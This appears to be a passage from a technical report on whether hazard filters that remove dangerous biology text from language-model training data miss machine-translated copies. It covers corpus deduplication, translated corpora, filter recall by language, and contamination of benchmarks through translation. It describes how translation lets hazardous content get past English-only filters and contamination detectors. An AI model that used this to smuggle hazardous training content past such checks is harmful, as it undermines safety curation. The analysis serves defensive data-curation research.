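| HPLT v2 | Within each crawl, at 80% overlap | Rule based on page code |
| HPLT 3.0 | Across all crawls, but within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese | Not restated |
| MaLA | Within each language and writing system, at 70% overlap | No step among the cleaning steps listed |

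The HPLT 3.0 paper doesn't specify whether deduplication "across all crawls" also compares documents in different languages, but this hardly matters with MinHash. It matters more that the paper doesn't mention the plug-in rule. Oepen and colleagues describe their pipeline as an updated version of the previous one and focus on what they changed, so the rule is probably still there, but a developer who relies on it should check the published code.

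Apertus, an open Swiss model, inherited these properties from its training corpus. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took text in 1,811 languages from FineWeb2, which was already deduplicated within each language, and devoted about 40% of the training data to languages other than English. They removed toxic text, personal data and pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls as well. If the garden centre had opted out, this would remove both its English and Spanish pages, but a content farm's copy would remain unless the farm had opted out too.

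Most other models have no documentation to check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that developers who publish only a model's weights often reveal little about its training data beyond the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Outsiders can't tell whether such a model's data included translated pages or whether a hazard filter covered them. Open corpora should be easier to check. Oepen and colleagues have announced that HPLT 4.0 will include the full pool of documents from before deduplication and filtering, close to 500 terabytes. Someone could then count how many translated pages each later step removes.

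## What happens when dataset builders translate English corpora themselves?

When a dataset builder translates an English corpus in bulk, every document in it gets a machine-translated copy, whatever its topic. The builders of two large open corpora, MultiSynt/MT and TransWebEdu, describe no hazard filter, so any hazardous documents in their English samples were probably also translated. MultiSynt/MT does record which English document each translation came from, so a developer can delete the translations of a removed document without software that can analyze the language they are in.

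### Two translated corpora

The MultiSynt/MT corpus, which appeared in July 2026, starts from Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token English corpus that Su, Kong and colleagues built from Common Crawl. The MultiSynt/MT team randomly sampled about 155 million documents, roughly 100 billion tokens, from the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC and translated them into 36 languages. The main set holds 4.8 trillion tokens, and the full release holds 7.1 trillion when each translation system's output is counted separately.

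The team used Tower+, a family of large language models specialised in translation, to translate the sample into 16 languages with a 9-billion-parameter version and into five of those with a 72-billion-parameter version. This took about 3.1 million processor-hours on A100 chips. Much smaller translation programs, OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT, covered all 36 languages. According to *MultiSynt/MT*, these programs processed each language in 100 parts, and each part took 23 to 30 hours on two graphics processors. That comes to about 4,600 to 6,000 processor-hours per language, an amount many university groups could obtain.

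*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, smaller version of TransWebEdu, for which Mistral, a general-purpose language model, translated about 54 million documents into French, German and Spanish. For the current version, the team translated a random 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, into nine languages with NLLB-200, a smaller model built only for translation. Including the English originals, the corpus now holds 1.7 trillion tokens.

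The sampling gives a rough probability for the first condition in the chain, that somebody made a translation. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a removed document in FineWeb-Edu has about a 1 in 13 chance of being in the sample. Each document is translated into all nine languages or none, as in the extreme case considered earlier for copies on the web. Of 1,000 removed documents in FineWeb-Edu, one would expect about 77 to be in the sample, which gives about 690 translations.

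OPUS's *transweb-edu v1syn* is a separate translation of part of FineWeb-Edu into 36 languages. It lists 1,358,048,000 files in 37 languages, including English. That is exactly 36,704,000 files per language, so it probably contains that many English documents with 36 translations each. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* (2025) also includes 558 billion tokens of translated synthetic questions and answers, about 8% of the release.

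### Why developers want this data

Many languages have little training text other than translations. The translated corpus MultiSynt/MT is larger than HPLT 3.0 in 28 of its 36 languages. For Maltese, it has 178 billion tokens and HPLT 3.0 has 1 billion, though for Spanish HPLT 3.0 is more than six times as large.

The MultiSynt/MT team trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and compared their average scores in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. A model trained on the OPUS-MT translations matched the final score of a model trained on HPLT v2 after only 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer. After the full 100 billion, it scored about 15% higher than the HPLT v2 model. But the team trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. They also warn that the whole gain may come from the quality of the English source rather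 than from translation.

*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* reports that TransWebLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on TransWebEdu, averaged 45.1% on tests in ten languages. Llama 3.2 averaged 42.3%, Gemma 3 44.3% and Qwen2.5 44.9%. These models are of similar size, and most of them were trained on far more text. Qwen3, which is slightly larger, averaged 47.4%. In Swahili and Welsh, TransWebLLM beat every other model in the comparison, including models built for those languages.

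Cheap translation seems to be good enough for such tests. In an earlier version of *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, a model trained on Mistral's translations averaged 47.2%, and one trained on NLLB-200's translations into the same languages averaged 46.7%.

Translated text has weaknesses that these averages don't show. Of all the models tested, TransWebLLM scored lowest on French grammar and vocabulary and on reasoning about everyday Indonesian life. Further training that included 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text raised its French average from 65% to 75%. In Norwegian, models trained on MultiSynt/MT did worse on idioms and local knowledge than models trained on native text. Both teams therefore have reason to mix translated and native text, and a developer who does the same could get copies of a removed document from both sources.

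### Filtering before or after translation

Suppose that an English sample contains 1,000 hazardous documents, that a builder translates each one once into 36 languages, and that an English hazard filter has a recall of 90%. If the builder runs the filter first, 100 documents get through, and the corpus ends up with 3,600 translations of them. If a developer instead runs the filter only on the English part of the finished data, all 36,000 translations stay. In general, with *N* hazardous documents, *L* languages and recall *r*, the numbers of translations left are

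filter first: *L* × *N* × (1 − *r*)

filter the English part only: *L* × *N*

A developer could also filter every language after translation, but the result would then depend on how well the filter reads each one. The table adds this case, with an invented recall of 60% outside English. **The other inputs are invented too.**

| Where the filter runs | English documents left | Translations left |
|---|---|---|
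| On the English source, before translation | 100 | 3,600 |
| On the English part only, after translation | 100 | 36,000 |
| On all languages, after translation | 100 | 14,400 |

Filtering before translation also takes less compute. For MultiSynt/MT, the builder would classify 155 million documents instead of up to 8.8 billion translated ones, and would not have to translate the documents the filter removed.

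However, the filter's mistakes also spread to every language. Any hazardous document it misses is translated along with the rest, and a harmless biology article it wrongly removes disappears from Maltese too, where there may be no native text to replace it. A deliberately broad filter, like the word list in *Deep Ignorance*, could therefore harm a small language's corpus more than the English one.

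### Did either project filter its source?

Neither team describes a hazard filter. *MultiSynt/MT* specifies a uniform random sample, with no selection by topic beyond whatever Nemotron-CC's quality classifier does. Su and colleagues summarise their method for Nemotron-CC as a combination of quality classifiers, rephrased text and less reliance on rule-based filters. Their summary may omit steps, so it doesn't rule out a hazard filter further upstream.

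The TransWebEdu team chose FineWeb-Edu for its quality, sampled it, and translated the sample without filtering it further. The dataset's page, britllm's *TransWebEdu*, lists no content filter either. FineWeb's developers had blocked some web addresses to reduce sexual and toxic material, but that wouldn't exclude a laboratory protocol on a university's site. FineTranslations, a dataset of text translated into English, was screened early for toxic or spam-like text, according to InfoQ (2026), but that is also a different target from hazardous knowledge.

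Selecting for quality may even make hazardous documents more likely to be included. The MultiSynt/MT team notes that its source favours factual prose and formal writing, and FineWeb-Edu favours educational value. A detailed technical document should score well on either measure. Nobody has counted the hazardous documents in these samples, though, and the number could be small.

### A filter that the team tested but did not apply

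The MultiSynt/MT team did test a filter for another kind of unwanted text, benchmark questions. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score too high on it, so developers often remove documents containing those questions, a step called decontamination. The team's software searched the English documents for runs of 8 to 13 words taken from 32 benchmarks. It flagged documents containing a matching run that occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus, since a more common run is probably a stock phrase.

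The software flagged 34,969 documents. The paper gives this as 0.0002% of the corpus, but

34,969 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 0.00023 ≈ 0.02%

so the printed figure is about a hundred times too low, probably because somebody put a percent sign after the fraction. The paper's percentages for individual benchmarks fit the higher rate. Its counts for individual benchmarks add up to exactly 34,969, so a document that matched two benchmarks may appear twice in the total, and the true number of documents could be a little lower.

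In their appendix, the team explain that they searched the English text because test questions can escape a search for matching words once they are translated. For the same reason, a hazard filter built for English is better applied before translation. To see whether the flagged documents mattered, the team trained two English models with 0.6 billion parameters, one with these documents and one without. The two models' scores stayed close throughout training, and the team released the translated corpus with the flagged documents still in it.

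That choice was defensible for benchmarks, where the worry is that many leaked questions will inflate an average, but it would be harder to defend for hazardous documents. Average scores on general tests are a poor measure of whether a model has learned a few rare facts, and a small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. Across all languages and translation systems, 34,969 documents correspond to as many as 2 million translated ones.

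### Removing translations by source identifier

A developer who downloads MultiSynt/MT can't filter the documents before translation, but can get almost the same result by looking up each translation's English original. Common Crawl saves pages in WARC files, which hold the raw page and details of the request, as Hugging Face explains. Each saved page has a record with its own identifier, a long code that works like a serial number. Every row of MultiSynt/MT stores the English original's code next to the translated text. This code is a *source identifier*, a label stored with a translated record that identifies the original record.

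To use the source identifiers, the developer needs a list of the identifiers of the documents it removed. A program then deletes every row of the translated corpus whose source identifier is on the list. Matching rows this way is called a join. It works as well in Maltese as in Spanish, because the program doesn't use the translated text. The developer doesn't have to keep the hazardous text once it has the identifiers.

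Suppose the apple-tree guide is in the sample. It can have up to 57 translated versions: 36 from the smaller programs, 16 from the smaller Tower+ model and 5 from the larger one. Three of these are in Spanish and one is in Maltese. They all carry the same identifier, so one entry in the list is enough to remove them. The developer still has to go through every file it uses, because the release comes in overlapping parts. One part holds the documents that every system for a language translated, another holds additional documents, and a third repeats everything in the first two.

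The process requires little computing. If a filter as broad as the *Deep Ignorance* word list removed 8.42% of the 155 million source documents, the list of removed documents would have about 13 million identifiers. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 210 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. The release has 15.6 billion rows according to MultiSynt, the group behind the corpus, so reading the files would take much longer than looking up the identifiers.

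### When the lookup fails

The most likely reason for a failed match is that the developer and the translators started from different crawls of the same page. Common Crawl creates a new record, with its own identifier, each time it saves a page. Suppose it saved the pruning guide five times, and the developer and the builders of Nemotron-CC each kept one record at random when they removed duplicates. Their identifiers would match only 20% of the time. Copies of the guide on other English sites make a match even less likely.

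The developer can reduce this problem by recording the identifiers of all the duplicates it discards, as well as the identifier of the document it keeps. A better solution is to run the English hazard filter on the English documents that the translators used. The identifiers on the list then come from the same records as those in the translated rows, so they will match, and the only documents missed are those the filter itself fails to flag. MultiSynt also publishes Nemotron-CC-sample-2, a dataset of 160 million rows that may be this English source, but the developer should check that its identifiers match before relying on it.

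The identifier can also get lost. britllm describes TransWebEdu's files by language and documents no column for a source identifier. Since the corpus includes the English originals, a developer might find the removed document in the English files and delete the same row in the other languages, if the rows are in the same order. OPUS offers its translation in several formats, including plain text and files for translation software, and these may not keep a label that leads back to the original page. A developer can also lose the identifier by keeping only the text when shuffling several corpora together, so the lookup has to come before that step.

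Copies made by third parties are the hardest to control. Some keep their source labels. A repost of FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, still has the record identifier, crawl name and page address in every row. But if somebody pastes the Spanish pruning guide from MultiSynt/MT into a website, Common Crawl will save it as a new page with a new identifier. Deleting a document from the official release also leaves older downloads unchanged. When OPUS accepts a copyright complaint, it removes the text from its next release, but anyone who has the previous release still has the text.

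Rewriting text before translating it can lose the link between the translation and its source page, even when one company does both. NVIDIA used language models to turn English web text into questions and answers, then translated those into 15 languages. To remove everything derived from one page, a developer would need that page's identifier on every question and answer, and NVIDIA doesn't mention such identifiers in its description of the release.

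## Does a hazard filter built for English miss a translated copy?

A hazard filter that matches English words will probably miss many translated copies, while one built on a multilingual language model may catch many of them. These are inferences from how such filters work. No one appears to have published a test of a hazard filter on translations of documents it had flagged. *Deep Ignorance* used English data, and Anthropic's study doesn't state which languages it covered.

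### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from a collection of 24,453 biology papers, which other researchers had assembled as a stand-in for hazardous text. The papers cover the subjects of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text, then checked whether each term on its own pointed to the hazardous subject. The team kept a term only if papers from this collection made up at least 40% of its occurrences, the rest being in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. (According to the paper's appendix, the terms came from the 15,231 papers in the training portion of the collection.)

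If a document contains two or more listed terms, the pipeline sends it to a classifier. Otherwise the document stays in the corpus without further checks, as did 91.58% of the documents in the main training phase. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, an *encoder* (a model that turns text into embeddings), which the team trained further on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the team added web pages and had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the pipeline removes a document if any piece scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

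The team's *strong filter* removes every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main phase, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The *weak filter* also uses the list alone in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and compared their accuracy on the three tests, where guessing yields 25%.

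| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. After 10,000 steps of further training to restore the knowledge, using about 300 million tokens from the biology papers, the filtered models were still noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model.

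These results are for English text, since the main corpus was DCLM and the classifier was also trained on English. In a test on held-out papers from the same collection, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but this doesn't show how well it would work in Spanish. O'Brien and colleagues list the web's many languages among the difficulties of curating training data. They didn't test translated copies, and their corpus would have contained too few to affect the results.

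### Anthropic's six methods

Chen and colleagues compared six ways to detect the weapons-related text that they wanted to remove:

- a small language model that they had trained further on labelled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that describes what counts as harmful
- a comparison of how well a general model and a model trained on harmful documents predict the text
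- the same comparison, with harmful documents in the second model's prompt instead of its training data
- fastText, a cheap classifier that scores words and pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of harmful names, with a score for how densely they occur

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 score of 0.96, was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used the small model, which scored 0.94. The drop in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

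(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Chen and colleagues don't state which languages their corpus or the classifier's training examples covered, and they report no results by language. They read samples of the flagged documents and judged them correctly flagged, which supports the filter's precision, but those samples wouldn't include a translated copy that the filter missed. The filtered model still scored 5.8 points above chance, and the study doesn't show whether translated text contributed to this.

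In the paper's experiments, adding the list of harmful names to the small model brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the model already caught most documents that contain those names. This might not hold for translations. Translation often leaves names unchanged, so the list could be more useful on text that the model handles poorly.

### Filtering single tokens

In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. On medical text, the largest model trained with token filtering performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30. The main experiments included no translated text.

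A token filter built for English might remove the hazardous words from the English half of a bilingual page but leave their translations in the other half. A document filter that flagged the English half would remove both halves.

Rathi and Radford also simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. When the error rate was low to begin with, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. The result is only a rough guide to the effect of missed translations, which wouldn't be random. The filter could work normally in English and miss nearly everything in another language.

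### A brewing guide in translation

A harmless paragraph shows what a word list loses in translation. Suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for growing brewer's yeast and uses this list of eight terms: "malt extract", "*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*", "Y-12", "stir plate", "yeast", "specific gravity", "flocculation" and "wort". The strain label Y-12 is invented. All eight terms occur in this paragraph:

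> To make a starter, dissolve 100 g of malt extract in 1 litre of water, boil it for 15 minutes and cool it to 20 °C. Add *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, strain Y-12, and leave the flask on a stir plate for 24 hours. The yeast is ready when the specific gravity has fallen from 1.040 to 1.010 and flocculation begins. Then add it to the wort at pH 5.2.

A Spanish translation might read:

> Para preparar un cultivo iniciador, disuelva 100 g de extracto de malta en 1 litro de agua, hiérvalo durante 15 minutos y enfríelo a 20 °C. Añada *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, cepa Y-12, y deje el matraz en un agitador magnético durante 24 horas. La levadura está lista cuando la densidad específica ha bajado de 1,040 a 1,010 y comienza la floculación. Luego añádala al mosto a pH 5,2.

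| Part of the text | In English | Unchanged in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Terms on the list | 8 | 2 |
| Species and strain names | 2 | 2 |
| Units and symbols | 3 | 3 |
| Numbers | 8 | 5 |

The three altered numbers differ only in the decimal comma, so a reader of the Spanish text still gets every quantity. Only two of the word list's eight terms, the species name and the strain label, still match in the Spanish text, which is just enough to escalate the document under a two-term rule. Without the strain label on the list, the English paragraph would still have had seven matches, but the Spanish one would have had only one and stayed in the corpus.

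Longer documents give the list more chances. If a document contains *k* different listed terms, and each survives translation independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least two survive is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ − kq(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹

A quarter of the terms survived in the brewing paragraph. The table uses that rate and a lower one. **Neither rate comes from a real hazard filter.**

| Listed terms in the English document | Chance of escalation if *q* = 0.25 | Chance of escalation if *q* = 0.10 |
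|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 3% |
| 8 | 63% | 19% |
| 20 | 98% | 61% |

An English word list might still catch a translated research paper full of technical names, but it is much more likely to miss a short page with a few listed terms. In practice, terms don't survive translation independently, since a program that leaves one species name unchanged will probably do the same with the others.

Nobody has published *q* for the *Deep Ignorance* list, but O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms from it. Some are names that translators usually leave unchanged, such as *Ixodes ricinus*, a tick species. Others are English phrases that a translation would replace, such as "vertebrate cells" and "memory B cells".

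### Classifiers trained on English

A fastText classifier like the one Chen and colleagues tested learns a value for each word and word pair in its training examples. If those examples are in English, it learns nothing useful about most Spanish words. In the brewing paragraph, only 3 of the 64 pairs of neighbouring words survive translation: "100 g", "20 °C" and the species name. The score would then depend on a few names and numbers, and on the classifier's default score for text it mostly doesn't recognise. That default could be on either side of the threshold, but most web pages are harmless, so a developer would probably choose a threshold that keeps pages with the default score in the corpus.

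An English encoder is harder to predict. ModernBERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so it can process Spanish text, and it may have learned some Spanish from stray passages in its original training data. But further training on English examples doesn't directly teach it to tell a hazardous Spanish document from a harmless one, so it could miss hazardous documents and also flag harmless ones.

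*Deep Ignorance* offers a little evidence that a filter can remove too much. The final training phase included Flan, a collection of exercises for language models, some of which ask for translations into French. The weak filter removed a document of these translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring, and O'Brien and colleagues call the removal an obvious false positive. They suspect that translation exercises often cause such errors because the classifier was trained only on English text. With a threshold of only 0.0105, slight uncertainty about unfamiliar text could be enough to remove it. However, this is a single example, and half of its text was English.

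If an English encoder flagged most non-English text, it would catch the translated copies along with much of the harmless text in those languages, giving it high recall but very low precision. A developer who wanted to keep the multilingual data would then have to raise the threshold, and the filter might miss the copies again.

The methods that compare two models work differently. They calculate

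score = loss of the general model − loss of the specialised model

where *loss* measures how badly a model predicts the text. The specialised model has learned from harmful documents, so it should predict similar documents better, which makes the score high. For an English document, the two losses might be 2.4 and 2.0, a difference of 0.4. For the Spanish copy, they might be 2.6 and 2.5, a difference of 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would then catch only the English version. These numbers are invented, and the size of the drop depends on how much of what the specialised model learned in English helps it predict Spanish. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both models, and a capable multilingual model of this kind might transfer quite a lot.

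### Classifiers built on multilingual models

A classifier that uses multilingual embeddings can apply what it learned from English examples to Spanish documents. Large language models such as Claude handle many languages, so Anthropic's prompted classifier could probably recognise much harmful text in Spanish. The small model that filtered the corpus might too, depending on the languages in its original training data.

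The best evidence for this kind of transfer comes from classifiers that detect text quality rather than hazards. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) put a small classifier on top of mmBERT, an encoder that supports over 1,800 combinations of language and script. In one experiment, they trained the classifier only on English text and used it to select the best tenth of the documents in English and 20 other languages. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of the selected text, clearly beat one trained on unselected text. It was also competitive with models trained on text chosen by classifiers that had been trained on other languages. Training the classifier on all the languages improved results only slightly more.

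This shows that a classifier can be useful in languages for which it had no examples. But the result may overstate how well a hazard filter would do. First, quality is a property of the whole text, whereas a few details can make a document hazardous. Second, misjudging a few thousand documents would hardly change benchmark averages, but it could be a serious failure for a hazard filter.

The cut-off matters too. Sabolčec and colleagues ranked documents within each language, so the ranking would not suffer if every Spanish document scored slightly lower than its English equivalent. Chen and colleagues report a single threshold of 0.939 for their filter. Under that rule, a document that scored 0.97 in English and 0.90 in Spanish would be removed in English and kept in Spanish, even if it was one of the highest-scoring Spanish documents.

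Hernández-Cano and colleagues avoided this problem in the Apertus toxicity filter by removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, using embeddings from a multilingual encoder. Removing a fixed share makes sense only if each language has roughly that much text to remove, and nobody knows what share of documents is hazardous. The classifiers also cover only nine of the corpus's 1,811 languages.

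Developers of chatbot safety classifiers have dealt with other languages for longer than developers of hazard filters have. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) rejects an existing classifier for multilingual tests because its training data were all English, but reports no error rate for it. The paper uses Gemini 2.0 Flash instead. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), developers translated harmful examples and matching harmless ones into 46 languages. They held back between 10% and 70% of the examples in each language to test the classifier on examples it hadn't learned from, with the largest shares in the languages with the least text. The same approach would work for a hazard filter, though web documents are much longer than chat messages.

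The pipeline in *CultureGuard* (2025) comes close to the missing test. It translates English safety examples into other languages and back into English, then compares the labels an English classifier gives the original and the back-translated text. This can show whether the two translations preserved the harmful meaning. But the classifier processes only English text, so the comparison doesn't show how it would label a Spanish version.

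### Why the order of the steps matters

A developer could replace ModernBERT with a multilingual classifier and still miss most translated copies. In the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, the classifier only receives documents that the English word list has escalated, so the recall of the whole pipeline is

share of copies escalated × share of escalated copies that the classifier flags

If the list escalates 25% of the translated copies and the classifier flags 90% of those, the pipeline catches 22.5% of the copies. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 25%. To catch more, the developer would have to translate the list or run the classifier on every non-English document.

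Running the classifier on every document may be feasible. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that classifying the escalated documents in the main phase took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.22% of the compute for training the model. Those were 8.42% of the documents, so classifying every document would take roughly 2.6%, or less if escalated documents are longer than average. A multilingual encoder might need more or less compute than ModernBERT.

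The chain of conditions in the first section used an invented figure of 80% for the share of copies that the hazard filter misses. If a quarter of listed terms survive translation, the two-term rule would miss 84% of translated documents that had three listed terms in English, but only 2% of those that had twenty. The miss rate depends on the documents as well as the filter, so a developer can't infer it from the filter's English recall.

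## Does a model learn the content from a machine translation?

A model can learn from a machine translation, but what it learns may be hard to retrieve in English. Models trained directly on translated exam questions did better on the English originals. In experiments closer to ordinary pretraining, models trained on a made-up fact in one language could rarely recall it in another. This difficulty in recalling facts across languages gives much less protection when someone asks in the language of the translation.

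### Which translation errors matter

A translation can be clumsy and still carry all the technical content. A wrong article or a stiff sentence rarely changes what a reader would do, but a few small errors can. Take this line from a recipe:

> When the milk has cooled, stir in 1.5 teaspoons of baking soda. Do not add salt.

The table lists five errors that translation software could make, given in English.

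| Kind of error | What the translated line would mean | Would a reader notice from the line alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15 teaspoons of baking soda | Probably |
| Unit | 1.5 tablespoons | Probably not |
| Technical term | Baking powder | Probably not |
| Negation | Add salt | No |
| Order of steps | Stir it in before the milk cools | No |

In Spanish the unit error is a matter of a few letters, because a teaspoon is a *cucharadita* and a tablespoon a *cucharada*.

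A long protocol has many such details. If each is translated correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, that is 82% for 20 details and 37% for 100. A flawless copy of a long document may therefore be uncommon, but a model can still learn nearly everything else from a copy with one wrong unit.

Errors in one translation of a document could also be offset by other translations of it. If three Spanish versions each get a certain detail right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right 97% of the time. In those cases, a model trained on all three gets the correct detail more often than the wrong one.

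### How well does software translate technical text?

Different systems' errors in technical terms are probably not independent, because the systems tend to fail on the same rare words. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) describes a test in which experts judged three commercial language models' translations of medical and philosophical Greek by Galen, a physician in the Roman Empire. Critical errors clustered around terms for body parts, diseases and the properties of substances. All three models failed badly in passages where more than 30% of the terms were rare. The translations often read well even where they were seriously wrong.

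Ancient Greek is an extreme case, and translation software has far more modern Spanish to train on. The same pattern probably holds in a milder form for an English protocol full of terms that seldom appear in Spanish. A wrong term in a fluent sentence would also pass a corpus's quality filters, so the model would train on the error.

Newer systems aren't always better at this. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse than ordinary language models at translating legal and medical texts. Both fields depend heavily on fixed terms.

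Much of the machine translation on the web is older than any of these models. Thompson and colleagues scored the quality of such text, but their scores cannot be used to calculate how often quantities are wrong or negations are lost, because one wrong digit may hardly change a sentence's score. Old copies of technical documents are probably less accurate than new ones, but it is unclear by how much.

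Even rough translations can teach a model a good deal, as the TransWebEdu results with a small translation program suggest.

### Training on translated exam questions

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained the models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on translated test questions and then tested them on the English originals. The questions came from three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and MathQA (mathematics). LLaMA3-8B also translated the questions and answers into seven languages. Each training run used one test in one language and went through it 36 times.

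The table gives some of the results for LLaMA3-8B, in percent correct on the English tests. The last column shows results on a version of MMLU with easier wrong options.

| Language of the training questions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA | MMLU, easier options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 | 90.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 81.0 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 62.8 |
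| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 29.5 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 52.7 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 47.1 |

On MMLU, training in Spanish brought about half the gain of training in English:

(80.6 − 63.8) ÷ (98.0 − 63.8) ≈ 49%

Training in German brought only about 4% of it. Training in Chinese or Korean even lowered the score on the reasoning test, and Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translation was the cause. European languages generally carried over to English better than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more word fragments with it.

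The last column gives reason to doubt that these gains reflect knowledge. For the easier version, the team replaced each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A question about a river might then offer a date, a chemical element and a composer alongside the right river. The untrained model's score rose by 26 points, as one would expect. The Spanish-trained model's score fell by 18 points, and the German-trained model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. These two models had apparently memorised which options are correct answers to some question, so they struggled when all four options were.

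On MathQA, by contrast, the Spanish-trained model scored 95.5% on the easier version of the test, far above the untrained model's 55.6%. The answers are mostly numbers, and digits look the same in Spanish and English. The numbers in the questions could therefore prompt the right answer without the model relating the two languages. This is some reason for concern about technical documents, where quantities often matter most.

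### Did the Arabic questions cause the gain?

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, varied the number of translated questions. They fine-tuned four smaller or older open models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Every model trained on English questions from the benchmark's training split, and some also trained on Arabic translations of 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU in English.

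| Model | No Arabic | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

Scores rise in all four rows, but this doesn't establish that the models learned the answers from the Arabic text. Abbas and colleagues report no control run with unrelated Arabic questions. They acknowledge that they kept no test questions out of the Arabic data for comparison, and that models with more Arabic also trained on more text in total. Some of the gain could therefore come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions.

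Llama's results point that way. With all the test questions in its training data, it got 43.1% of them right. If it did equally well on the exposed tenth in the 10% run, those questions would raise its overall score by only

0.10 × (43.1 − 33.2) ≈ 1 point

The actual rise was 4.9 points. Unless the model memorised that tenth far better, most of the gain came from practice or from chance differences between runs. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing and ended just above it, so its gain is also weak evidence of knowledge. Mistral is the most convincing case because its score hardly moved at 10% and rose by 11.3 points at 100%, as we would expect if the model had to see a question to benefit from it.

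The team repeated the experiment with XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage it can read during the test. Llama and Gemma improved, Qwen dipped before it improved, and Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114 with all the Arabic questions. Apart from these mixed results, the test is a poor measure of remembered facts because the passage contains the answer.

They then tried to detect the exposure with Min-K%++, a method that looks for text that a model predicts with unusually high confidence. It scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on the English MMLU questions, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors Yao and colleagues tried also missed nearly all of their translated training data. So a developer can't conclude from a clean result on the English document that the model never trained on a translation of it.

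Abbas and colleagues propose checking instead whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma, agreement rose from 27% to 85%. But this measure also counts matching wrong answers, so a model that always picked the same letter would score 100%. Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of its agreement must have been on wrong answers.

Translated test questions also occur outside such experiments. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 242 multilingual test sets and found that 56% of their language versions were translated from English. It describes leakage between versions of the same test set as still poorly understood.

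### One page among billions

Test questions are a poor substitute for a web page. Each question is paired with its answer in the same format as the later test, whereas a model has to extract the facts from a page of prose. A fine-tuned model is also tested after little other training. In pretraining, a page is one of billions, and hundreds of billions of words may follow it.

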